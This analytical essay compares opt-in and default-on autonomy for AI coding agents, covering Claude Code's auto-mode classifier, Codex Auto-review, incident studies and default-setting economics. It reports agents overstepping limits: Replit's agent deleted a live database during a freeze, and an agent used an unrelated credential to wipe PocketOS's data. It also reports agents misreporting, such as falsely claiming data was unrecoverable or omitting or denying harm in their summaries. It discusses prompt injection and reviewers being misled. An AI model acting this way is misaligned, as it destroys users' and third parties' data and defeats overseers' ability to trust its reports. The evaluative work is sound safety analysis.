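Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the post that introduced the mode, called Claude Code's old default of asking first "purposefully conservative". Auto mode then went from an option for a few customers to the usual starting point in about eight months.

| Date in 2026 | Status of auto mode |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Opt-in preview on the Team plan for companies |
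| 10 July | Available to all Claude Code users, still opt-in |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late October | Default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans |
| By late November | Default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan |

Anthropic was also cautious about the new mode at first. Team plan administrators had to approve it before anyone on the plan could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026), and Anthropic recommended running it in isolated environments.

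Enterprise customers and people who use Claude through a cloud provider got auto mode as the default later than Anthropic had planned. In August, Anthropic meant to extend the default to them within a month. On 23 September, its documentation page *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual mode, where the user approves actions, as the starting mode for both groups. By late November, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for them in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

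Some sessions still start in manual mode, including automated runs, which a script starts with nobody present to answer prompts, and sessions in organisations that Anthropic has configured for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Older models don't support auto mode, and administrators can turn it off for everyone. When an automated run is in manual mode, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless somebody has arranged approval in advance.

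A user who had already chosen another default keeps it, though Claude Code may prompt her once about changing it. That is mild compared with the repeated phone calls American banks made to customers about overdrafts. But people who stay in manual mode are offered the switch more persistently. When Claude Code requests approval for a shell command, one of the options both approves the command and switches the session to auto mode, so the user sees it just when she is most likely to want the prompts to stop.

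### How the review works

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files, and edit those inside the project folder, without review. Anthropic exempts the edits because programmers can inspect them afterwards with version control, software that keeps a history of changes. The user's narrow allow-rules still apply, but Claude Code suspends the very broad ones, which would otherwise let the most dangerous commands skip review.

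The classifier looks at what remains, mainly shell commands, web requests and the use of outside services. It works in two stages:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no to the question of whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
2. If the filter flags the action, the same model considers it again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.

Suppose a programmer asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of the code. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and tries to delete them. Anthropic, which took this example from its own incident log, wants the classifier to block the deletion because it can't be undone and the programmer may have meant only the copies on her own computer.

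The session continues after a block. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method and not to work around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision. The classifier also doesn't see the web pages and other material the agent has read, because these can contain prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to make the agent act against its user. A separate check scans this material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

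The drawback of this protection is that if the agent proposes to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

### A different default in Codex

OpenAI's Codex relies first on a sandbox. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes a standard profile that lets the agent change files in the project folder and read much of the rest of the computer, but gives it no network access. Codex asks for approval before the agent goes beyond such limits. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends these requests to a second agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this changes who reviews a request without widening what the sandbox allows.

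*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A user in manual mode would have faced 720 prompts instead of three.

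The sandbox did most of this work, since it made 93% of the actions safe enough to run without asking anybody.

The Codex reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does, including the agent's messages to the user and the results of earlier actions. This additional material could also mislead it. When Anthropic gave its classifier the same kinds of material, it got worse at recognising overreach. OpenAI's testers found that Auto-review could sometimes be misled into approving a command, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

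Trębacz and colleagues call Auto-review "a safer default", but in early September OpenAI still required users to opt in. OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of a sample settings file for Codex, lists the user as the default reviewer and Auto-review as the alternative. By the end of April, Auto-review already accounted for most of OpenAI staff's own use of the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens.

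### What the error rates measure

Both companies have published miss rates for their reviewers.

| Product and date | Dangerous actions in the test | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Claude Code, March | 1,000 generated attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, August | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | 12% before changes, 7% after |
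| Codex, April | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% |
| Codex, April | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% |

Claude Code's miss rates of 17% in March and 7% in August can't be compared directly, because the tests used different actions. The original 52 cases came from an agent that was trying to help and went too far, while Apollo's attacks were malicious by design. When Anthropic published the August results, it did not say how the improved classifier would do on the original 52. The classifier has since moved from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

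The figures also don't show which company has the better reviewer, because even within one product the result depends on what the test includes. Codex's miss rate for prompt injections rises from 0.7% to 9.8% when the test also covers destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed.

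The 17% is also imprecise. It represents about nine misses out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The true rate may be higher because of how Anthropic collected the cases. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or it was flagged later. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which a classifier could easily miss too.

Anthropic measured false alarms on a much larger sample, 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code. The full review wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. The fast filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, but it would have missed only 6.6% of the overreach instead of 17%. Adding the second stage therefore cut false alarms by about 95% but more than doubled the misses. That tradeoff may suit someone who wants to leave an agent working for hours, but someone whose agent handles irreplaceable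 files might prefer to be interrupted.

Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a session. If auto mode's classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, found that about 10% of its sessions included a blocked action, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But we can't tell how much harm those blocks prevented without knowing how long the sessions were and how many of the blocks were correct.

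### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, because tests on prepared examples don't show how much harm reaches users. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. A model then scored each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database.

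Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The share was also higher for manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This is the closest that Anthropic's evidence comes to real use, but flagged sessions are a selected sample. The share of all sessions that end in serious harm is the share that the safety systems flag multiplied by the share of flagged sessions with such harm, and Anthropic published only the second figure. If its systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of manual sessions and 0.072% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode would lose its advantage if its sessions were flagged about 2.6 times as often as manual sessions. Nothing suggests that they were, but a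 difference in either direction is plausible. For example, an agent that works alone for longer has more opportunities to do something that attracts a flag.

The two groups of users probably also differed. Auto mode was still opt-in, so people may have chosen it for particular kinds of work. If they kept risky jobs in manual mode, as Anthropic advised, manual approval would look worse than it is. But if auto mode sessions were longer, the comparison may understate how much safer each action was in auto mode. A randomised trial could separate these explanations.

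### Tests by outside firms

Anthropic also had two outside firms test auto mode, and published the results itself. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a two-week pilot in which it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Apollo tested the classifier again on other attacks Anthropic had never seen.

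On these unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The fall from 12% to 7% covers both the unseen attacks and the ones Anthropic had used to make its improvements, so it could exaggerate the progress, though probably not by much. If the old version had missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, the new one would miss half of that 12% and 2% of the other 88%, which comes to just under 8%.

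Trajectory Labs, the other firm, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

This result is limited evidence about automated review because review had almost nothing left to catch. In bypass mode, which has no review, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The Codex figures are better evidence that a default with review can help. In Full Access mode, which has neither a sandbox nor a reviewer, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time, and switching to Auto-review prevented more than two-thirds of them. The sandbox may account for part of that reduction, since Auto-review keeps it in place.

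Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the browser, so its test left out safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic build into their browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The 720 attempts repeat 72 scenarios, and a model that resists an attack once will often resist it again, so they provide less evidence than 720 separate scenarios would.

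All this evidence about Claude comes from Claude Code, as Anthropic acknowledged when it extended auto mode to most of its other apps in October. Programmers usually have version control, and often tests, to reveal mistakes. The shop owner from the earlier example has neither for his email, and a classifier that works well on shell commands may be worse at predicting whether a message will offend a supplier.

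### Unclear requests and the user's control

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had permitted the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but the classifier sometimes treated such a remark as consent. It also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of similar ones. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

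On this kind of question, the user has an advantage that a better model can't entirely remove, because she knows what she meant by "clean up" and the classifier has to infer it from what she typed. An approval prompt puts the question to the only person who can answer it with certainty, provided she reads the prompt. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to clarify the task, so a misunderstanding may go unnoticed for longer.

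Users keep some control, but have to exercise it earlier and in more exact terms. If someone tells the agent not to push her code to the shared server, the classifier will block attempts to do so. But it takes this boundary from the conversation, and can lose it when Claude Code shortens a long one. Only a separate rule in the settings guarantees that the boundary will last. To permit a force-push, the user must name the branch as well as telling the agent "you can force-push". For a few kinds of action, such as sending secrets outside the company, permission in the conversation may not be enough, and the user then has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

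She also sees only one of the classifier's two kinds of mistake. Claude Code notifies her when it blocks an action and keeps a list of recent blocks, so she can object to a false alarm. When the classifier allows something it should have stopped, she may not find out until she notices the damage. Complaints about automated review could therefore make a company less cautious, since users can report every needless block but only some of the misses. Critics of opt-in say that complaints have the opposite effect and make companies too cautious.

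### Careful and typical reviewers

Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is arguably a regression for careful reviewers, and claimed in August that the mode is at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". Both can be true, because the first statement compares the classifier with careful reviewers and the second compares it with average users.

In the test with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, so a human reviewer would have to catch more than 89% to beat it. For the overreaching actions in Anthropic's March sample, the reviewer would have to catch more than 83%. Volunteers in Yan's study who were asked to approve each action of a simulated assistant caught about 60% of a different set of overreaching actions. People who know their own projects well could do much better, but nobody has measured how many can match the classifier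 or keep doing so through a long day of prompts.

Anthropic also made the two claims for different purposes. In March it was offering auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise use bypass mode, and for work where careful checking wasn't worth the trouble. For someone leaving bypass mode, even a classifier that misses 17% of overreach is a large improvement. In August Anthropic was choosing a default for people who had expressed no preference. Its new evidence shows that many of them were probably getting little protection from prompts. It doesn't show that careful users would be as safe in auto mode as they are with prompts, since none of the August tests measured them separately.

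Changing the default doesn't automatically help the people in bypass mode, who have the most to gain. When a session starts, Claude Code applies the default only if the user hasn't specified a mode, so someone who always launches it with the command that skips permissions will keep skipping them. The new default mostly switches people who were still answering prompts, whether carefully or carelessly. It may also keep some of them from moving to bypass mode later out of frustration, which was Gusto's reason for adopting auto mode.

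Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to systems that a business depends on. Manual mode prompted users to do this even if they had never heard the advice, because the agent stopped to ask for approval. In auto mode, they have to recognise that a task is risky before the work begins and remember to switch the prompts back on.

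## The safety case for keeping autonomy opt-in

Auto mode relies on users to recognise a risky task before it begins. Defenders of opt-in want a person to think about the risk earlier than that, when deciding whether the agent may act alone at all. Their case has five premises:

1. An agent can do things that nobody can undo.
2. Strangers can steer an agent through prompt injection.
3. The damage can fall on people who never chose the agent's settings.
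4. People who switch a feature on know that it exists, and so may watch it.
5. A default-on feature exposes every user to the same fault at once, whereas an opt-in feature lets its maker learn from fewer users.

Irreversible damage, hidden instructions and harm to outsiders are reasons for care with any agent, whether the user turned it on or it was on by default. The claims that users who opt in are more watchful and that developers can learn from a smaller group of users are the only ones specific to opt-in, so the case depends heavily on them.

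### Damage that nobody can undo

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents overwriting, deleting or leaking files. Most came from GitHub issues, where users report software faults. The paper counts 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

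Among the incident and attack reports that showed whether the user could recover, 31% of cases were easy to repair, 29% took considerable effort, 17% ended in partial loss and 23% in total loss. In 42% of the cases, the harm reached beyond the project folder, where version control usually doesn't help. A separate collection of coding-agent failures, *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), found data loss in 31.1% of its incidents.

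The reply is that makers can build in a way to undo an agent's changes. The researchers who collected the 290 reports also built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

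If makers adopted a file system like YoloFS, lost files would be a much weaker reason to keep agents off. But no file system can recall a sent email or make a stolen password secret again, so YoloFS still asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to restrict certain actions, but a weaker reason to switch off the whole agent.

### Why incident reports give no rate of harm

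In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let the agent act with automatic approval. In 31, the user saw an approval prompt that did not show what the command would do to the files. The two groups overlap slightly, and the researchers count 105 reports in which user review failed in some way.

Defenders of opt-in can cite the 80 as harm from unsupervised agents, and critics can cite the 31 as harm that prompts failed to prevent. Neither number measures how dangerous a setting is, because nobody knows how many sessions ran under each setting without trouble.

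The 80 reports make up 28% of the collection, but the rate of reports per session depends on how many sessions ran with automatic approval. If a quarter of all agent sessions did, roughly the share of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode, automatic approval would have produced about 1.1 times as many reports per session as the other settings. If only 5% did, it would have produced about seven times as many. Users may also be more likely to report a wiped drive than a small mistake, or less likely to report a loss they blame on themselves.

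*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily collections of incidents mislead. A generative AI system took the action in 336 of its 487 records, and among those, the share with real harm rises steeply with autonomy. But many records describe weaknesses that researchers demonstrated without hurting anyone, including 23 of the 25 records about agents that needed approval. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full registry to give each level of autonomy the same mix of sources, most of the pattern disappeared.

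| Autonomy in the event | Real harm, 336 records | Real harm, full registry after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 8% | 42% |
| Needed approval | 8% | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 24% | 34% |
| Fully autonomous | 54% | 45% |

The reweighted figures aren't rates of harm either, and those for agents that needed approval are based on very few real incidents. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate risk, even though their employer sells security products for agents and might gain from alarming numbers. Such reports can still show how a particular failure happened and which setting was in force.

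### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives. SaaStr says it had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then claimed that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it himself.

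Kumar and colleagues classify the agent as semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands without asking for approval of each. Lemkin had chosen to use an agent, but he hadn't chosen this level of autonomy over a more cautious one. According to SaaStr, Replit had no mode for planning without risking changes and no way to enforce a freeze. SaaStr had also assumed that the test version of the app had its own database, but it shared the live one.

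Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025) and announced a planning-only mode and separate databases for development and live use. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the separation was in a beta test and would reach all users automatically. Replit thus restricted the agent's access by default while keeping the agent itself enabled.

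Some experimental evidence supports that remedy. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, each with a control version that lacked only the suspected hazard. In the rebuilt Replit incident, the agent has to fix a bug, and the project's tests wipe whatever database they use. Current models destroyed the live records in about half of the sessions where the tests shared the live database, and in none of the 15 sessions where the tests had a temporary one.

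The replications also suggest why Lemkin's warnings failed. Wang and colleagues took the incidents that each model repeated most often and restated the relevant rule in the user's message. The models still caused harm in 67% to 80% of sessions. Instructing an agent is evidently a poor substitute for a setting that limits what it can access.

### A wiped drive and a lost backup

In late 2025 a Greek photographer asked Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to help him write a program to sort photos. While clearing temporary files, the agent deleted everything on his D drive and bypassed the recycle bin. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that he was using Turbo mode, which runs commands without asking. He was not a developer and accepted part of the blame, but he thought Google should have guarded against an obviously dangerous command.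 He had backed up most of the files on another drive.

One Antigravity user who lost files seems to have chosen automatic execution himself, since other users criticised him for it and he didn't dispute their account. In a forum post titled *CRITICAL BUG*, another user blames a similar loss on automatic execution being on by default. Nobody has verified that claim. If it is right, people have lost files under this setting both when they chose it and when they didn't.

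The third case, from April 2026, involves PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to run their businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how the Cursor editor's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a mismatch between login credentials during a routine task. The agent searched for another credential and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created it for managing web addresses and did not know that it also allowed data to be deleted. The agent used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. In nine seconds, it deleted the live database and its backups, which were stored on the same volume.

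Crane had chosen Cursor and written safety rules for the project, but he doesn't say whether Cursor was set to run commands without approval. The incident therefore isn't evidence for or against that setting. If the agent needed approval, somebody approved the deletion. Otherwise, a prompt might have helped, because the command contained the word "volumeDelete". Railway's system didn't require confirmation in either case.

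All three users wanted an agent, so making the agent itself opt-in would have changed nothing. A narrower default might have helped. The photographer's drive might have survived if Antigravity had asked before deleting files outside the project folder, and PocketOS's data would have survived if Railway's credentials had allowed only the task Crane created them for.

Product defaults did not cause the breaches that occurred when laboratories tested their own agents. One example is the attack on Hugging Face, which Wang and colleagues trace to an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026.

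### Instructions from strangers

Anyone who knows the address can send a hidden instruction to an agent that reads email all day, and the agent might obey it. Keeping the agent off removes that risk. Wang and colleagues found 89 demonstrated attacks on commercial products, 76 of them prompt injections.

Attackers have caused much less of the known harm. Of 72 incidents with real victims in the same catalogue, 62 involved no attacker, and only two were prompt injections. Agents mostly did damage while attempting ordinary tasks, by acting on the wrong target or using powers that nobody had limited. Attacks may be rare, or victims may not notice them. In the 290-report study, the cases that affected users never discovered typically involved stolen credentials, and security researchers reported them.

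Models also differ widely in how well they resist instructions from untrusted sources. Wang and colleagues tested five current models on incidents in which the agent had followed such instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 28% of its sessions. The sessions reconstruct known failures, so the percentages don't apply to everyday use.

Malicious add-ons were a worse problem, with harm in 49% to 73% of sessions depending on the model. The user asks the agent to install a tool, and the agent follows the tool author's setup instructions. Opt-in offers little protection here because the user chooses deliberately but has been deceived about what she is choosing.

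Agents with little autonomy can also be vulnerable. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data even if the recipient never clicked on it. Kumar and colleagues put the event at their lowest level of autonomy because the leak happened while the recipient was using Copilot for something else. A maker could keep automatic sending switched off and still leave a way for data to get out by letting an assistant read every email and load images from the web.

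### People who never chose the setting

On Saturday, the day after the PocketOS deletion, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says that Railway's chief executive later helped restore the data. If so, the data loss wasn't permanent, but anyone left waiting for a car had still wasted part of their Saturday.

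Those customers had no say in how Crane configured Cursor. Opt-in couldn't have given them one, because the person who turns on an agent consents only for herself. Defenders can answer that fewer active agents put fewer outsiders at risk, and that when someone deliberately turns an agent on, it is at least clear who accepted responsibility. Those points have some merit, particularly for an email program with millions of users who have never asked for an agent.

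An opt-in default doesn't help outsiders much once a user has opted in, though. A supplier who gets an offensive message from a shop owner's assistant is no better off because the owner enabled it himself. To protect the supplier, the maker would have to restrict what the assistant can send to strangers, whether the owner or the maker turned it on. Harm to third parties is therefore a stronger argument for limits that remain after opt-in than for opt-in itself.

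### Whether people who opt in keep watch

A user who switches on an agent knows that it might act, so she can make a backup first, try it on unimportant files and check the results. Experienced Claude Code users also interrupt their agents more often than beginners do, though that may be due more to practice than to opting in.

A user can know about a feature without knowing what could go wrong. The photographer knew he was in Turbo mode, but he didn't expect that a command for clearing temporary files would reach the whole drive. Lemkin didn't know that his databases were shared, and Crane didn't know what his credential could do. Even constant attention might not have saved PocketOS, because few people could read a command and stop it within nine seconds.

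Agents also don't reliably report their own mistakes. In the 290-report study, 68% of agents whose reaction was known carried on as if nothing had happened. Wang and colleagues checked the final messages of sessions in which a model had done damage. Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 such sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. A user who reads only the agent's summary may not be supervising the agent effectively.

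Opt-in still has a modest advantage over default-on. A person who doesn't know that an agent is running has no reason to look for missing emails or to make a backup in case it deletes something. Opt-in rules out that situation, provided the switch is clearly labeled with what it does, but it can't make the user competent or attentive.

### One fault and many users

Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, whereas people make different ones at different times. In one replication by Wang and colleagues, photos were kept in Apple's iCloud, which can leave an empty placeholder on the computer. In all three of their test sessions, Codex and Claude Code, running on models from different companies, both copied the placeholders as if they were the photos and then deleted the originals. If such an agent were on by default, everyone who gave it that job with photos stored this way could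 lose them in the same week.

A smaller release would reveal the fault at less cost. Let *p* be the chance that a fault harms a given user and *n* the number of users in a trial. If cases are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault strikes one user in 10,000, a trial with 30,000 people has about a 95% chance of producing at least one case, and harms three people on average. A release to ten million people would harm about 1,000 if the fault struck before the maker could fix it. The trial works only if victims notice the fault and report it. If one in ten does, the maker needs a trial with 300,000 people for about a 95% chance of receiving at least one report.

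The people in the trial also have to resemble those who will use the feature later, and volunteers often don't. In Wang and colleagues' replications, differences between incidents accounted for 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models for only 2%. If programmers volunteer first, the maker could run the trial for a year without seeing the problem an agent would cause in a shop owner's mailbox.

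A maker could instead turn the feature on for a random 1% of users. That sample would represent all users, and a fault would still harm only a few people, but they wouldn't have agreed to the risk. Users who opt in accept the risk but are a biased sample. A sensible maker might use these volunteers to find the obvious faults, then invite people from groups that the volunteers don't represent.

Makers can test a new model for known failures without involving users. Wang and colleagues say that rerunning their replications on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47. When they tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 63 of them, it caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for five earlier models. It also no longer deleted the iCloud photos. Such tests cover only failures that somebody has already reported, so a gradual release is still useful for finding others.

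A developer can justify making a feature opt-in at first because it needs to learn how the feature works in practice. Once it has good evidence from a wide range of users, it needs another reason to keep the feature opt-in. Anthropic, for example, offered auto mode as an opt-in preview before making it the default.

### What European law requires

European law has rules on both default settings and human oversight, though neither requires that every agent be opt-in.

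Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires data protection by default. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, may by default process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit covers how much data the controller collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. The default settings must also not expose personal data to an indefinite number of people unless the individual intervenes.

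For an email assistant, this is mainly a limit on access. A feature that summarises today's messages doesn't obviously need ten years of old ones, so a default that let it read them would be hard to defend. An assistant that publicly posted a user's travel plans without involving her would be even harder to defend. But if a feature needs only a little data to do its job, Article 25 doesn't require the feature to be off or to ask before each action.

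Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with autonomy more directly, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A stream of prompts that people approve without reading would be a weak way to meet that last requirement.

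These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law postponed the high-risk obligations for systems listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The list includes tools for recruitment and credit scoring. Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't* gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices and lifts. It includes human oversight among the postponed duties.

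An assistant that answers a shop's email is probably not in the high-risk category, but one that ranks the shop's job applicants probably is. Even for a high-risk assistant, the provider can decide under Article 14 whether a person approves each step or supervises in some other way.

### When opt-in drives users into bypass mode

The main reply to the safety case draws on the critics' argument about prompts. Users who find a cautious setting tedious may turn off its protections, as in bypass mode, and end up less safe than under a looser default. In one case from the 290-report study, a Cursor user wanted the agent to clean up duplicate files, but deletion protection blocked this, so the user disabled it. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The study also found that sandboxes often block legitimate work, such as running tests. The agent then asks to run the command outside the sandbox,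 and after enough of these requests some users stop using the sandbox.

Requiring approval can keep an agent from finishing its work even when the user reviews every request carefully. In some of their replications, Wang and colleagues added a simulated user who approved only the actions the task required. None of the five models caused any harm in these sessions, but GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) in sessions without a defence. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks weren't identical. Still, a real person who lost that much work to a safeguard would have a strong reason to remove it.

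Defenders of opt-in autonomy can answer that makers choose whether to offer bypass mode. A maker could allow it only inside a sandbox, or leave it out. That would protect some users who would otherwise turn it on out of impatience, but others might move to a product with fewer limits, and it would penalise developers who already use the mode safely.

The reply is weak against a single, clearly labelled switch, but stronger if the user has to turn the switch on again for every folder and every session. An all-or-nothing switch has a different problem, because someone who wants an assistant to archive newsletters must also let it write to strangers.

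The reply also applies only to people who already want an agent to do more. A conservative default can therefore protect someone who has never opened the settings page while leading an impatient programmer to choose the least safe setting.

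## Comparing the costs of the two defaults

No default suits every user, so a maker can compare how much total harm each one does to people who end up with the wrong setting. Economists have studied the same problem in workplace pensions, where an employer has to choose one default for staff who want different things.

### How economists choose a default

Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, model an employee who starts at a default savings rate, *d*, although another rate, *s*, would suit her best. Changing the rate takes time and trouble, and how much varies because some weeks are busier than others. In each period she either makes the effort and moves to *s* for good, or stays where she is and loses

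κ(*s* − *d*)²

where κ is a constant. A default twice as far from her ideal rate therefore costs her four times as much.

Waiting for a quiet week can be sensible, but many people wait too long because of present bias, which makes them care much more about today's effort than about next week's. Suppose an email assistant costs a user 40 cents a week in small mistakes, and switching it off would take effort that she values at $10. Switching it off now would save her $20.80 over a year, more than the effort is worth to her. But if she counts future costs at only half their value, waiting a week seems to cost $5.20, which is half of the $10 effort plus another 40 cents of mistakes. That is less than $10 today, so she puts it off, and the following week she faces the same comparison. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports an experiment on savings accounts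 in Afghanistan and attributes the default effect largely to present bias and the mental effort of comparing options.

In the model, present bias means that people for whom the default is moderately wrong can lose more in total than people for whom it is badly wrong, because a bad enough default makes people act at once. A user whose assistant insults a customer switches it off that afternoon, but one whose assistant writes slightly stiff replies may put up with them for years. It can therefore be a mistake to pick the default that the fewest people leave, which is one of the rules Thaler and Sunstein suggest.

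The best default in the model depends on how much employees differ and how strongly they procrastinate:

- If they want similar things and procrastinate little, the employer should set the default in the middle of what they want.
- If they differ more but still procrastinate little, a default towards one end can be better. Employees far from it leave quickly, and those close to it lose little by waiting.
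- If they procrastinate heavily, the employer should have no default and make everyone choose, even if their wishes differ only slightly.

An autonomy feature that is simply on or off has no middle setting, so its maker has to pick one end or ask.

The model assumes that employees know better than their employer what is best for them. Carroll and colleagues think this is roughly true of how much to save but not of which funds to buy, for which they prefer a well-chosen default. Knowledge about agents is similarly split, since the maker knows far more about how often its agent deletes the wrong file, while the user knows which files she could bear to lose.

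The best default also depends on why people stay with it. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) show this in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, which compares explanations including the effort of opting out, procrastination and inattention. If 70% of dissatisfied users leave an assistant on, some may have decided that finding the menu isn't worth the trouble, while others may never have thought about it. The 70% figure doesn't distinguish between these groups. Forcing users to deal with the setting would be a real inconvenience to the first group, but the second might gain a lot from a moment's thought.

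### A worked example

A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, is enough to compare opt-in with default-on. Of every 100 people who have an email program, suppose 60 would gain $50 a year from letting its assistant act alone, and the other 40 would lose $20 a year, mostly in time spent correcting it. Under opt-in, 6 of the 60 switch the feature on, and none of the 40 do. Under default-on, all 60 keep it on, and 12 of the 40 switch it off.

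| Per user of the email program, per year | Opt-in | Default-on |
|---|---|---|
| Share running the feature | 6% | 88% |
| Gains | $3.00 | $30.00 |
| Losses | $0.00 | $5.60 |
| Net benefit | $3.00 | $24.40 |

Default-on is better by $21.40 per user when only the effects on users are counted. But it also produces 82 more active users per 100, and any of their agents might harm a third party. Default-on is therefore the better default only if the expected third-party harm from each active user is below $21.40 ÷ 0.82, or about $26.10 a year.

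Expected harm is the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage. If each active user has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing $50,000 of damage to others, the expected harm is $5 per user per year, and default-on is still the better default. If the damage is $500,000, the expected harm is $50, and opt-in is better.

For other numbers, let *g* be the share of users who gain and *G* the gain to each, and let *M* be the loss to each of the others. Let *a* be the share of gainers who would switch the feature on under opt-in, and *r* the share of losers who would switch it off under default-on. Default-on is better if third-party harm per active user is less than

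[(1 − *a*)*gG* − (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*)*M*] ÷ [(1 − *a*)*g* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*)]

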